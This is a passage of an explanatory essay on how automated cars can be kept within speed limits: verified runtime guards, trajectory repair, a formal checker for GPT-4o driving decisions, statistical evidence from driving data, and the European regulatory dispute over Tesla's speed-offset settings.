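The guard built by Bohrer and colleagues does cover speed. It supervises a ground robot that drives through a series of waypoints, each with a position, a curvature for the path leading to it, and a minimum and maximum speed. They proved in KeYmaera X that the robot stays within a set distance of its path and obeys the speed limits. They also proved that the robot can always reach the waypoint, so the guard doesn't ensure safety just by keeping it still. If the guard rejects a command, the robot brakes as hard as it can.

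The speed limits apply only at the waypoints. On a road with waypoints 100 metres apart, a car could do 60 km/h between them and still satisfy the theorem, as long as it had slowed to 50 km/h by the next one. The researchers chose this looser rule because it makes the robot break the monitor's conditions less often. To enforce an ordinary speed limit, they would need to add the constant-limit condition or place the waypoints very close together.

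The guard was tested with conventional controllers in AirSim, a driving simulator whose physics is more detailed than the model used in the proof. The simulated vehicle stayed close enough to the model for the proof to apply, but more aggressive controllers broke the model's assumptions more often.

In *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues built a similar guard for a neural network meant to steer a US Army off-road vehicle. In a simple simulation, the guard worked and the network reached more than 99% of the randomly chosen waypoints that were reachable according to the proof. The real vehicle responded less promptly and accurately than the simulated one. The researchers retrained the network in a better simulator, and the army's testers found that it followed the path more closely than the old controller, though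 it "feels like a student driver". The guard still assumed that the vehicle could change its steering instantly, so they couldn't use it on the real vehicle.

Their task includes a maximum speed, but the proof covers only conditions on position and direction. The speed limit is used only in training, as a penalty proportional to the excess speed. The proof took several months of work, mostly because of the geometry of steering, which a speed cap doesn't involve.

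### Checking the whole plan before driving it

A clamp checks one command at a time, which can cause problems in the middle of a manoeuvre. Suppose a car is on a country road with a limit of 100 km/h, and its network plans to overtake a lorry travelling at 80 km/h by speeding up to 110 km/h. If the car needs to gain 50 metres on the lorry, this takes 6 seconds at 110 km/h. If the clamp holds the car at 100 km/h, it takes 9 seconds, and the car spends the extra 3 seconds in the oncoming lane. A guard that checks the whole planned trajectory would reject it before the car pulled out.

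According to Manas and colleagues, many planning systems now check each plan against formal rules such as "always stay within speed limit", and reject the plan or let a safety supervisor intervene if it fails. *Legal Decision-making for Highway Automated Driving* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2023) puts such a check in a separate module after the planner. The module continuously compares the car's predicted speed with the upper and lower limits. When it predicts a violation, it gives the software that computes the final trajectory a new target and new constraints. In simulations based on recorded Chinese highway traffic, the share of driving that complied with rules on speed, following distance, lane changes and overtaking rose from 13.85% to 84.46%. The module eliminated all "active" violations, so the remaining ones were presumably caused by other drivers, for example by cutting in.

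Once a guard rejects a plan, the car needs another one quickly. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Xing and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that saves time by looking for the latest point at which a change can still prevent the violation, keeping the plan up to there and rewriting only the rest. Suppose a plan holds 80 km/h up to a 50 km/h sign 150 metres ahead. The car would break the limit after 6.8 seconds, and with braking of 2 m/s² it would have to start slowing down after 3.4 seconds at the latest.

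To rewrite a trajectory, the program computes which states the car can reach while obeying the rules and finds a smooth trajectory through them. It then checks the new trajectory against the rules again, because the computed sets of states are slightly too large and could let through a trajectory that breaks a rule. In the proofs of the previous section, an oversized set could only cause a false alarm.

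The researchers tested the method on 150 recorded scenes from German roads, using formal traffic rules that include the speed rule R_G3. Where the original trajectory broke both the speed rule and the safe-distance rule, repair succeeded 98.5% of the time. Two methods that planned a new trajectory from scratch succeeded 97.7% and 98.4% of the time but were much slower. In one scene, repair took 0.13 seconds and the others took 1.4 and 1.7. The car in that scene was within the posted limit but broke R_G3's braking limit.

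They also drove a Volkswagen Multivan whose planner ignored traffic rules. The repair program made the van stop at a stop line, where it waited about five seconds instead of the required three because the onboard computer was overloaded. The test didn't involve a speed limit. Such delays would matter more for a speed limit because the guard's proof assumes a maximum cycle time.

### Checking the decisions of a language model

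The same kind of check works for a language model that makes driving decisions. In Lin, Illing and Althoff's *SanDRA* (2025), a program describes the traffic scene in words, and OpenAI's GPT-4o replies with three pairs of actions, such as "accelerate" and "change to the right lane", ranked from best to worst. SanDRA translates each pair into temporal logic, so that "accelerate" means an acceleration above 0.2 m/s² throughout. It adds the traffic rules, including R_G3, and computes which states the car could reach while satisfying both the actions and the rules. If the car could reach no such state at some future moment, SanDRA rejects the pair and tries the next. If all three fail, the car follows an emergency plan that SanDRA has computed in parallel.

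Putting the traffic rules in the model's prompt made little difference to how often its first choice was safe, so the researchers recommend putting them in the checking program. The checks add little delay, since each took 0.03 seconds on average and GPT-4o took 5.6 seconds to reply.

The SanDRA paper compares its system with DiLu, an earlier language-model driver with no formal check, in three simulated highway settings with 30 runs each. DiLu completed between 53% and 93% of the runs in each setting without a collision. SanDRA completed every run without a collision when it accounted for every possible movement of the other cars. But all the runs obeyed the speed limit, including DiLu's, so the experiment doesn't show whether the check would have stopped a model that tried to speed.

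### A sign recognised too late

The guard's hardest case is a limit that it learns about too late. A car is doing 50 km/h when its camera first recognises a 30 sign 20 metres ahead. To pass the sign at 30, it has to brake at

(13.89² − 8.33²)/(2 · 20) = 3.1 m/s²

The German rules in the second section count anything above 2 m/s² as abrupt. The guard can brake at 3.1 m/s² and obey the limit, or brake at 2 m/s², pass the sign at 38 km/h and stay over the limit for a little more than a second, or 11 metres. If the software needs half a second to recognise the sign, only 13 metres remain, and obeying the limit requires braking at 4.7 m/s².

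How early the car recognises the sign decides what the guard can do:

| Distance at which braking begins | What the guard can do |
|---|---|
| More than 31 m | obey the limit with gentle braking |
| 6 to 31 m | brake abruptly or break the limit briefly |
| Less than 6 m | break the limit, even with full braking of 10 m/s² |

Whatever the guard's design, any proof that the car obeys each new limit must assume that the guard learns of the limit early enough. A map can usually provide enough warning, but it may not show temporary signs.

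Critics object that a guard enforcing one rule may make the car break another, such as the duty not to brake abruptly. If the car brakes hard from 13.89 to 8.33 metres per second and the driver behind brakes just as hard but 1.5 seconds later, the gap between them shrinks by 1.5 × (13.89 − 8.33) = 8.3 metres. A driver following at 8 metres would therefore hit the car in front, while one following at 20 metres would have plenty of room.

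SanDRA ran into a similar conflict in a recorded German city scene. The car was approaching a junction too fast and too close to the vehicle ahead. It couldn't restore a safe distance without braking abruptly, so none of the language model's choices satisfied all the rules, and the emergency plan brought the car to a stop. Lin and colleagues had written an exception that counts abrupt braking as justified when it is part of an emergency plan. Ma and colleagues instead rank the traffic laws, and their module follows the most important one when several conflict. Both methods resolve the conflict, but someone has to decide on the exception or the ranking beforehand.

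### How often the guard intervenes

A guard that constantly overrules the network could make the car unpleasant or useless. With traffic rules switched on, SanDRA used emergency braking in about a quarter of all time steps. In the least crowded setting, the car covered 86 metres per run, compared with 114 metres when the system ignored the traffic rules. Kopylov and colleagues had a similar problem with an early version of their proof, whose condition rejected too many of the waypoints from the vehicle's planner. They had to find a less cautious condition and redo the proof.

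Most of SanDRA's interventions had little to do with the language model's choices. The simulator usually placed the car too close to the one in front, so the car had to start by braking. The distance rule triggered these interventions, not the speed limit. A guard that only caps speed depends on far fewer things, and it doesn't affect a network that stays below the limit.

A network trained on human driving may often issue commands that would take the car to 53 in a 50 zone. The clamp would then intervene in nearly every cycle, but passengers would only notice the car driving steadily at 50. A backup controller that braked hard each time would make the car lurch. For a constant limit, a clamp is therefore better than a switch to emergency braking, and the size of the corrections matters more than their number. Engineers can also leave the guard on during training, as Prebet and colleagues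 note for shields, so that the network learns to drive with it.

### What the guard has to trust

A guard that has been proved correct still fails if its inputs are wrong. If the speedometer reads 2 km/h too low, the clamp holds the car at 52 while the display shows 50. Bohrer and colleagues' formal guarantee assumes perfect sensors, though they say engineers can widen the guard's tolerance to allow for errors of a known size. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to uncertain sensors and imprecise motors and brakes, so the monitor's proof accounts for these errors.

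To enforce a constant limit, a speed guard needs only the car's speed, the cycle time and the limit. Unlike a guard that prevents collisions, it doesn't need to detect other vehicles or predict what they will do. Wheel sensors measure the speed, so a camera fault that affects the network won't also affect the speed measurement.

The limit itself is harder to protect. If the guard gets it from the same sign-reading network as the planner, a misread sign gives both the wrong limit. A separate source, such as a map, helps only if it is correct and up to date.

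### Networks that output no speed

Many end-to-end networks never output a speed, but the guard can usually work one out. Nvidia's Alpamayo outputs accelerations, which a clamp can limit using the measured speed. If a network outputs future positions, the guard can divide the distance between them by the time between them. Positions 1.5 metres and 0.1 seconds apart imply a speed of 15 m/s, or 54 km/h. If a network outputs pedal positions, the guard can cut the power as the car approaches the limit, much as speed limiters on lorries do, and brake if the car is going downhill.

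The speed limit is harder for the guard to determine than the car's speed. An end-to-end network may react to a sign without reporting the limit, so the guard needs its own map or sign reader to determine the current limit, the next one and the distance to it. Engineers who replaced a modular system with one large network would have to bring back part of the old design, and a sign reader would probably be another neural network.

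Waymo's AI-based layer that checks trajectories could enforce a speed limit, but it may not check speed against the posted limit. A single line of code after that layer to cap the speed would be easier to prove correct than the layer itself, though it would still need the right limit.

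## Relying on driving data instead of proof

Engineers can prove that a guard keeps the car below whatever limit it receives, but not that the limit is the right one. They would need a precise description of every scene in which a camera might misread or miss a speed sign, such as those with faded paint, low sun or a lorry parked in front of the post, and nobody has one. Those who rely on driving data conclude that the only way to find out whether a car obeys the limit is to let it drive and count how often it speeds.

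Counting violations also tests the whole system together, including perception, because it compares the car's measured speed with the legal limit. Each proof in the earlier sections covered only part of the system. If the camera misreads a sign, or a programmer forgot about downhill slopes, the count includes the resulting violation even if nobody had thought of the cause.

Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for the European approval of its driver-assistance system, says the car's trajectory results from "continuous probabilistic optimization" and is therefore incompatible with traditional, deterministic rules. This doesn't follow for a speed limit, because a clamp can limit the output of any network, however the network computes it.

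### A safety case for the speed limit

Regulators mostly favor driving data over proof, but they want more than a mileage total. California and the new UN rules now both require a safety case. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also requires light vehicles to complete at least 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and then at least 50,000 more without one.

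A safety case starts from one claim and splits it into smaller ones until there is evidence for each. For speed, the main claim might be that the car exceeds the applicable limit less than once per million kilometres. Three smaller claims could support it:

- The car follows the commanded speed closely enough (evidence: track tests).
- The command never exceeds the system-determined limit (evidence: a proof about the clamp).
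- The system-determined limit is almost never above the applicable one (evidence: road data).

An assessor can then challenge each claim separately, or ask whether the three together imply the main one. Proof and data can therefore support the same safety case. The hard part is deciding how much data the third claim needs.

### How many clean kilometres are enough

Suppose a car breaks the limit *r* times per kilometre on average, and the violations are independent of each other. The chance of seeing none in *n* kilometres is then e^(−*rn*). This chance is 5% when *rn* is about 3, so

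*r* ≈ 3/*n*

After a clean record of *n* kilometres, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is 3/*n*. If the true rate were any higher, such a record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

| Distance without a violation | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 400 km | 7.5 per 1,000 km |
| 80,000 km (California's 50,000 miles) | 1 per 27,000 km |
| 3 million km | 1 per million km |

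If the car breaks the speed limit once during testing, it would need to drive about 4.7 million kilometres, instead of 3 million, to support the same claim of at most one violation per million kilometres.

A test team that covers 400 km in three days would take about 60 years to reach 3 million km. Customers' cars can cover that distance much faster. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's system in April 2026. According to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system soon drove about 24 million km in the Netherlands. At that pace, they would cover 3 million km in little more than a week.

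The only speed limit in the car's own log is the one its software was using. If the car drives at 48 km/h in a 30 km/h zone that it has misread as a 50 km/h zone, the log shows no violation. To find the violation, someone has to compare the log with an independent and correct record of the limits. RDW reports no "relevant incidents" in those 24 million kilometres, but it gives no count of speed violations.

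The log also has to be complete. According to a letter published by Senator Markey's office, Tesla's crash data are self-selected and may undercount some of the most serious incidents, because no data arrive from some crashes. The 3/*n* rule cannot correct for violations missing from the log.

Some kilometres are also more informative than others. If a car drives the same 4 km street a hundred times without a violation, those 400 km are mostly evidence that it obeys the limit on that street. On a hundred kilometres of motorway with one limit, the car may have to read only a few signs. Counting changes of limit would make more sense. After 3,000 changes without a violation, the upper bound is one violation per 1,000 changes.

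### Why an update or a border weakens the record

The bound applies only to the software that drove those kilometres, so strictly, the count should restart at zero after every update. For example, speed data from before Tesla cut its European speed margin from 50% to 10% probably make the current version look worse than it is. Retraining a network could just as easily make older data look better than the new version's behaviour. Because retraining can change every weight at once, engineers can't isolate a few changed lines and show that they don't affect speed.

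A manufacturer can replay recorded drives through the old and new versions of the software and argue that they behave alike. Some of the old version's driving record then still counts, but how much is a matter of judgement, and that judgement is harder if the software changes all the time. Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026) quotes a spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry who called Tesla's product "a learning system that continuously processes new and additional information". If that is literally true, no version stays fixed long enough to build up a record.

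In a new country, the same software has to drive on different roads. Tesla's test cars had driven 40,064 miles (about 64,000 km) in Finland with the system. Even if they never broke a speed limit there, the data can't rule out a rate of one violation every 21,000 km. The company's 6.5 billion miles of customer driving worldwide add little evidence about Finland, because few of those miles, if any, involved Finnish signs.

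In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*, the road-safety organisation ETSC says other EU countries should wait for safety evidence from Dutch roads before they recognise the Dutch approval. By the same reasoning, Dutch evidence would only partly carry over to Finland.

### Scenarios in a simulator

Simulation can produce test data faster than driving on roads. Engineers describe a type of scene, such as a car approaching a lower limit, with a few numbers: the car's speed, the distance at which the sign comes into view, the angle of the sun and how much of the sign a branch hides. A program draws these numbers at random, runs the driving software and records whether the car speeds. After 3,000 independent draws without a violation, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of one violation per 1,000 scenes.

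This is a probability per simulated scenario. It applies to the road only if the simulated cameras and brakes behave like real ones and each kind of scene is as common in the simulator as in reality. Suppose the software fails at 0.1% of clearly visible signs and at 5% of partly hidden ones. If 2% of real signs are partly hidden, the overall failure rate is

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5% ≈ 0.2%

or one sign in 500. If 6% are partly hidden, it is about 0.4%, or one in 250. The test results are the same in both cases, so the simulator can't settle which is right. Its real advantage is that engineers can run the hidden sign thousands of times and weight the results afterwards, while a road test has to wait for hidden signs to turn up.

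UN negotiators have considered this problem. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a June proposal that would make manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

### A statistical guarantee for the next trip

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that needs neither a simulator nor a model of the road. For each of 99 past trips, an engineer records the car's largest excess over the speed limit, which is negative if the car stayed below the limit throughout. The engineer sorts the 99 numbers from smallest to largest. If the next trip resembles the past ones, its number is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the order, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th. If the 95th number is −1 km/h, the engineer predicts that the next trip will stay at least 1 km/h below the limit. Such predictions are right at least 95% of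 the time on average.

The method assumes that the trips are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 trips was equally likely. A software update or a move to a new country between the 99th and 100th trips breaks this assumption. The method also needs many trips. With *n* past trips, it can't guarantee a chance lower than 1/(*n* + 1) that the next trip exceeds all of them, so guaranteeing a risk of one in a million takes 999,999 past trips.

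Driving data looks more useful in combination with a guard. The sign reader can output a set of candidate limits, and engineers can use past signs to adjust the size of the sets until they contain the true limit at least 99.9% of the time. The guard then enforces the lowest candidate. If a blurred sign might say 30 or 50, the guard holds the car to 30, which is too slow if the limit is 50 but within the posted limit either way. The set lacks the true limit, and the proof about the guard can fail, for no more than about one sign in 1,000. This rate covers only signs that the camera detects, because a missed sign produces no set.

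### What Tesla's figures measure

Tesla said in a study released in September 2026 that its cars don't speed excessively and that they match the surrounding traffic, Claims Journal reports. In *Slovenia approves FSD Supervised and becomes Europe's sixth country to approve FSD*, Alvarez (2026) summarised the speed result as 98% of driving at or below the median traffic speed.

The same percentage appears on Tesla's dashboard, but it covers a much narrower set of situations there. Tesla took 708 random samples from its European test fleet, all from moments when the car was already above the system-determined limit, the software had raised its permitted maximum above that limit, and at least one other vehicle was travelling the same way. Excluding slow traffic left 680 samples. The car was faster than the median of the surrounding vehicles in 12 of these, and it did not exceed the speed of the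 fastest surrounding vehicle in any of them.

All 708 samples show a car above the limit that its software had registered. The study doesn't report how many samples were at or below that limit, so nobody can calculate from it how often the cars speed. If the traffic in a 50 zone is doing 58 km/h and the Tesla 57, the study counts this as a good result. Tesla argues that the raised maximum corrects for limits that the software has got wrong, in which case some of the 708 cars may have been driving legally. But if the software registers a 30 zone as a 50 zone and the car drives at 48, the sample leaves it out, because the car is below the registered limit.

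Another of Tesla's studies comes closer to measuring a compliance rate. Its test cars repeatedly drove fixed routes in six European cities, and a safety driver intervened when necessary. The cars passed 3,471 of 3,539 tests at digital speed signs, or 98.1%, and 649 of 652 in school zones. A pass means only that the driver didn't intervene, so a car going 4 km/h over the limit would presumably pass if the driver tolerated it. Tesla also states that the routes, which it chose for their difficulty, aren't meant to be statistically representative.

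### What Waymo's figures measure

Waymo's *Advancing Vision Zero* (2025) states that the company's cars respect speed limits, but it gives no rate of violations. The study behind it, *Potential Safety Benefits Associated with Speed Limit Compliance* (Campolettano, Kusano and Victor, 2025), estimates how many lives would be saved if everyone in Phoenix and San Francisco obeyed the limit on surface streets. It uses Waymo's cars as its example of a fleet that keeps to the limit, so it assumes the compliance that a safety case would have to demonstrate.

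The study does contain some evidence, though. On two dry weekdays in September 2024, Waymo's cars recorded their own speeds and those of oncoming human drivers. Depending on the road, 33% to 49% of the human drivers were speeding. On San Francisco's 30 mph streets, less than 0.05% of the 84,457 observations of Waymo's cars were above about 31 mph. On Phoenix's 35 and 45 mph roads, more than 40% of the observations of Waymo's cars were at the limit, as one would expect if software capped their speed.

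Each observation is an average speed over a stretch of road between intersections, which can hide a short violation. A car that covers three quarters of the distance at 28 mph and the rest at 34 mph averages 29.3 mph, which appears to be within the limit on a 30 mph street. Waymo must have the momentary speeds, so it could presumably publish an accurate rate of speeding.

Waymo's public safety page covers far more driving, 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. This is strong evidence of safety, but not of obeying speed limits, because a car can speed for years without crashing. If Waymo could show that its cars never broke a limit over that distance, the upper bound on their violation rate would be one per 145 million kilometres.

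As of early December 2026, neither Waymo nor Tesla appears to have published how often its cars exceed the speed limit. California may eventually provide an outside count, because its new rules let police send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car commits a moving violation. That count would include only the violations that officers detect.

### The zone that an average hides

Even a published rate wouldn't satisfy those who want a proof, because an average can hide a fault that occurs every time in one kind of place. Suppose one kilometre in 10,000 is a school street. A car that broke the limit once in every 100 km of school street and obeyed it everywhere else would break it only once per million kilometres overall, but its obedience elsewhere wouldn't protect the children on those streets.

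Tesla's fixed-route results suggest that failures do cluster like this. The daytime results come in six groups, which appear to be the six cities. In one group, the cars passed all 1,344 tests at digital speed signs. In another, probably Copenhagen, they failed 33 of 248, or 13%. That group contains 7% of all such tests but almost half of the 68 failures. Its 248 tests are consistent with 31 runs past the same eight signs. If so, failing at one particular sign on every run would account for 31 of the 33 failures. In a Belgian group's road test, the car exceeded the limit on most of the 30 km/h stretches tested, which also suggests that failures cluster.

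Defenders of data can count each kind of zone separately, but twenty kinds of zone, by day and by night, in dry and wet weather, make 80 categories. Showing a rate below one violation per million kilometres in each would take 240 million kilometres without a violation, most of them on roads where cars seldom drive. Someone also has to think of the right categories beforehand, which removes part of data's advantage over proof.

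The clamp's proof has no such gaps between categories, since it holds equally for limits of 30 and 120. With a proved clamp in the car, most of the road data could therefore be used to check that the clamp receives the right limit each time the limit changes. That data would still be valid after the planner was retrained, and would have to be collected again only if the sign reader, the map or the rule for choosing between them changed.

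## Whether an automated car may ever exceed the limit

A clamp can hold a car to 50 km/h or to 55, and the same proof works for both. No proof can settle whether a car may ever exceed the legal limit. Someone has to decide that before engineers write the specification, and carmakers, governments and road-safety groups disagree about it.

### Reasons to let the car go faster

In September 2023 a UN working party was drafting the rules for driver assistance that became Regulation 171. GlobalAutoRegs' *DCAS* (2023) records that the carmakers' international association, OICA, argued that drivers should decide on the speed. OICA said only a driver can judge a misread limit, poor road signs, an ambiguous situation, the flow of traffic or an inaccurate speedometer.

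Tesla's European system has had two settings that put this view into practice. The speed offset lets the driver choose a percentage by which the car may exceed the limit the system has determined. Contextual Max Speed lets the software raise the maximum itself, based on camera images. According to Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, this setting adapts the car's speed to other traffic when the detected limit is uncertain or inaccurate. With an offset of 50%, the highest Tesla originally offered, the car may go up to 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, but it still adapts its speed to the situation.

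Traficom also reports two reasons for the offset. If the software registers a limit that is too low, the car could travel too slowly for the road unless the driver can let it exceed that limit. Tesla adds that a car driving strictly at the limit could disrupt traffic when other drivers ignore it.

Emergencies are another reason to allow a car to exceed the limit, because speeding up can be the safest way to finish overtaking or to escape a vehicle closing in from behind.

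Some people would allow a small excess even without an emergency, because police usually do. In England, police guidance has long suggested prosecuting only at speeds at least 10% plus 2 mph above the limit, which is 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission asked in their 2018 consultation on automated vehicles whether driving software should ever be allowed to exceed the limit within such tolerances. The tolerance allows for inaccurate speedometers and for drivers who can't watch them constantly. Software can check the speed ten times a second, so it needs much less allowance. If every automated car used the whole tolerance, a 30 mph limit would in practice become 35 mph.

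### What speed and speed differences do to crashes

Some evidence supports the traffic-flow argument. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre told the 2023 meeting that roads with a wider spread of vehicle speeds had more crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Assessment of speed variance* (2023). The Centre concluded that managing the speed of all vehicles works better than managing the speed of only some. If the traffic in a 50 km/h zone is doing 58, a single car that obeys the limit widens the spread.

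But a busy road with many junctions probably has both more varied speeds and more crashes, so we can't use this kind of correlation to work out how much danger one car adds by obeying the limit. Such a car may not stand out much either, since at least half of the human drivers that Waymo's cars recorded on streets in Phoenix and San Francisco were within the limit. A car at the limit also slows the faster drivers stuck behind it, which can narrow the spread of speeds.

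The evidence that speed itself is dangerous is much stronger. Suppose a child steps out 26 metres ahead of a car, and the car takes one second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². From 50 km/h, it stops just in time. From 55 km/h, it hits the child at about 28 km/h, and from 75 km/h, at about 68 km/h.

The Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson found that the number of fatal crashes on a road rises with roughly the fourth power of the average speed of its traffic. If everyone drove 10% faster, fatal crashes would increase by about 46%, since 1.1⁴ is 1.46. Matching the surrounding traffic therefore reduces one risk while increasing another, and neither OICA nor Tesla has shown that the reduction outweighs the increase.

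### Reasons for a hard cap

The Swedish Transport Administration, which runs the country's roads, objects mainly to building violations into the software. In a letter of 30 April 2026, quoted by TimesLIVE, it wrote that "allowing automated systems to systematically exceed legal speed limits risks undermining the legal framework". A manufacturer can install a speed offset in every car it sells, whereas a human driver who speeds breaks the law on one trip.

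ETSC, the European road-safety organisation, told the UN meeting in 2023 that nothing justifies a driver setting a speed above the limit. It wanted assistance systems to enforce whatever limit they detect but, according to GlobalAutoRegs, accepted an override with the accelerator pedal as a good compromise. The driver could therefore still go faster in an emergency or when the software has misread a sign. The disagreement is only about whether the software may exceed the limit by itself, or on a standing instruction, without the driver pressing the accelerator.

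The pedal also weakens the argument from misread signs, because an offset corrects them poorly. If the software reads 30 on a road with a limit of 80, an offset of 50% raises the maximum only to 45, so the driver still has to intervene. If it reads 50 in a 30 zone, the same offset allows 75. The offset also applies on every road where the software has the limit right.

Auto.cz's *Tesla FSD znovu naráží na rychlostní limity* reports that ETSC objects to Contextual Max Speed's use of other cars' speeds, since people who are speeding are no guide to what the law permits, but accepts that road layout, markings and infrastructure can help software work out the limit. Europa Press' *Grupo de seguridad de la UE pide retrasar la votación* (2026) quotes ETSC's complaint that other drivers' violations could be used to justify the car's own.

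### What Regulation 171 allows

Regulation 171 permits some of what OICA wanted. The working party chose option 1, evidently the more permissive of two, with support from France, Germany, Japan and the UK. Norway preferred the other option. It regarded driver assistance as a step towards fully automated driving and saw no use in postponing the question of speed limits.

The system must keep the car at or below the current maximum speed (paragraph 5.3.7.4.6). The driver can set this maximum in place of the system-determined limit (5.3.7.4.5), up to the highest speed limit in the country. If a driver sets 60 km/h in a 50 zone, the software may drive at 60, but it must show a visual signal while the car is above the limit it has detected.

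If the speed limit falls from 50 to 30, the current maximum must automatically drop to 30, even if the driver had set 60. A driver who had set 25 keeps 25. If the limit instead rises from 50 to 70, UNECE leaves the manufacturer to decide, and document, what happens to the driver's setting of 60.

Paragraph 5.3.7.4.9 forbids the system from letting the driver set a "default offset" above the system-determined limit. With an offset of 10%, the driver would choose once, and the car could then do 55 in a 50 zone and 33 in a 30 zone. Under the regulation, a driver who wants to speed has to choose a speed for the current road, and choose again after the limit drops. The technical tolerances in paragraph 5.3.7.4.10 are meant for things like speedometer error, and a margin the driver picks to go faster hardly counts as one.

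For a proof, the important point is that 5.3.7.4.6 concerns the current maximum and not the limit. If *M* is the current maximum, the provable statement is

G (*v* ≤ *M*)

and the guard from the earlier section proves it with *M* in place of *L*. The proof is just as sound when the driver has set *M* to 60 in a 50 zone. A manufacturer could truthfully announce a proof that its car obeys the UN's speed rule, and the car could still be speeding.

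### The dispute over Tesla's settings

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, gave Tesla's system a provisional national approval. RDW used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which lets an authority approve new technology that doesn't fit existing rules if the manufacturer shows that it is at least as safe. RDW had tested the system for more than 18 months and now requires monthly reports from Tesla instead of annual ones. Other EU countries may recognise such an approval, but it becomes valid across the EU only after a vote by the member states.

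The Swedish letter, which followed twenty days later, recommended a vote against the system unless the ability to exceed the limit was removed. The Swedish Transport Agency, a separate body, casts Sweden's vote and was still working out its position in June. Traficom wrote that month that it accepted the system's safety benefits but worried about the offset, because speeding is very common in Finland and many drivers might use the setting to speed on purpose. It also pointed out that software based on deep learning may perform poorly at speeds and in situations outside its training.

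The member states' committee discussed the system on 30 June without voting. A week before its next meeting, on 6 October, ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) called on the governments to reject both speed settings, though not the whole system. ETSC argued that the offset breaks paragraph 5.3.7.4.9 and that the Article 39 exemption doesn't cover it. Tesla's own summary supports the claim about the exemption. In the last of its five requests for exemption, Tesla asks to let the software exceed the detected limit to suit the surrounding traffic, but none of the five mentions an offset set by the driver.

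The October meeting also ended without a vote. On 3 November RDW approved changes that, according to Afonso, Tesla had requested. The maximum offset fell from 50% to 10%, and the offset now resets to zero every time the driver starts the car. UA.News' *Tesla limits speeding for driver-assistance system in Europe* adds that other speed functions are off by default, although RDW didn't specify which. The system is also now called Tesla Assisted Driving. *Tesla schimbă regulile pentru șoferii din Europa* links the changes to Germany, which had made its support conditional on a smaller offset and a less misleading name.

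The reset may help Tesla comply with the wording of the UN rule, since a setting that disappears after each trip is arguably not a "default". Within a trip, though, the setting still raises every limit the car encounters, which is presumably what the rule was meant to prevent. The reset also falls short of the removal demanded in the Swedish letter. Even removing both settings wouldn't stop the car from using wrong limits. Auto.cz notes that neither setting was used in the Belgian road test in which the car sped through 30 km/h zones.

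The committee had planned to meet on 1 December, ecomento reports, but may now vote on 15 December. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish* reports that the draft agenda for that date includes the words "with possible vote". Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Germany has said it will support the system. France had refused to authorise it as it stood, but announced in early December that it would also vote in favour, as Boursorama's *La France va soutenir l'autorisation de la technologie d'aide à la conduite* reports. The two countries have about a third of the EU's population, so without them nearly all the others would have had to agree. If the vote fails, the Dutch approval and the national approvals based on it lapse after six months.

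The vote also matters for other carmakers. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* explains that if the member states authorise the system, EU law obliges the Commission to adapt the rules to the new technology, in this case by proposing amendments to Regulation 171. Traficom expects this to take about two years. Any manufacturer could then use what the exemption covers, and a 10% margin could become part of the specification for all of them.

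### Ranking the rules

Suppose lawmakers decide that a car may exceed the limit only to avoid a collision. Engineers can't encode this as two strict rules, "never exceed the limit" and "never collide", because a planner that must satisfy both would find no plan when the only way to avoid a collision is to speed up.

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues proposed a solution in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). A rulebook is a ranked set of rules. Each rule is a function that gives every possible drive a number, which is 0 if the drive obeys the rule and higher the more seriously the drive breaks it. For the speed limit, the number could be the most the car exceeds it by, in km/h. For collisions, it could be the speed of impact.

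The ranking then determines which of two drives is better. Drive A is at least as good as drive B if, for every rule on which A does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which A does better. A drive that speeds by 6 km/h and hits nothing is therefore better than one that stays at the limit and crashes, provided that the collision rule ranks higher. Some pairs of rules can remain unranked, for instance if lawyers can't agree on their order. Some drives then can't be compared, and the engineers have to refine the ranking before the car can choose between them.

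Minimum-violation planning uses such a ranking to choose a plan. When the rules form a single list, the planner keeps only the candidate plans that break the top rule least. Among those, it keeps the ones that break the next rule least, and so on down the list. If any candidate plan obeys every rule, the planner picks one that does.

A common alternative is to add up weighted penalties, but this lets a planner break the limit for a small gain. If it weights a minute's delay as heavily as 5 km/h of speeding, it will speed by 5 km/h whenever that saves more than a minute. A planner that ranks the limit above punctuality never speeds to save time.

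A strict ranking can also make the car speed unnecessarily. Suppose the top rule measures the probability of a collision, and driving at 58 with the traffic instead of at 50 lowers it by one in a billion. The planner then has to speed, because even a tiny improvement on a higher rule outweighs any violation of a lower one. It would in effect be treating keeping up with traffic as an emergency. To prevent this, the collision rule should give 0 to all ordinary driving and a positive number only when a crash is imminent. Regulation 171 provides a usable threshold, defining a collision as imminent if braking at less than 5 m/s² can't avoid it.

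### A lorry with failed brakes

A self-driving car is travelling at 50 km/h on a single-lane road with a limit of 50. A lorry 10 metres behind it has lost its brakes and is rolling at a steady 60. The car can't get out of the way until a second lane opens 100 metres ahead. Braking would make things worse, so the collision counts as imminent.

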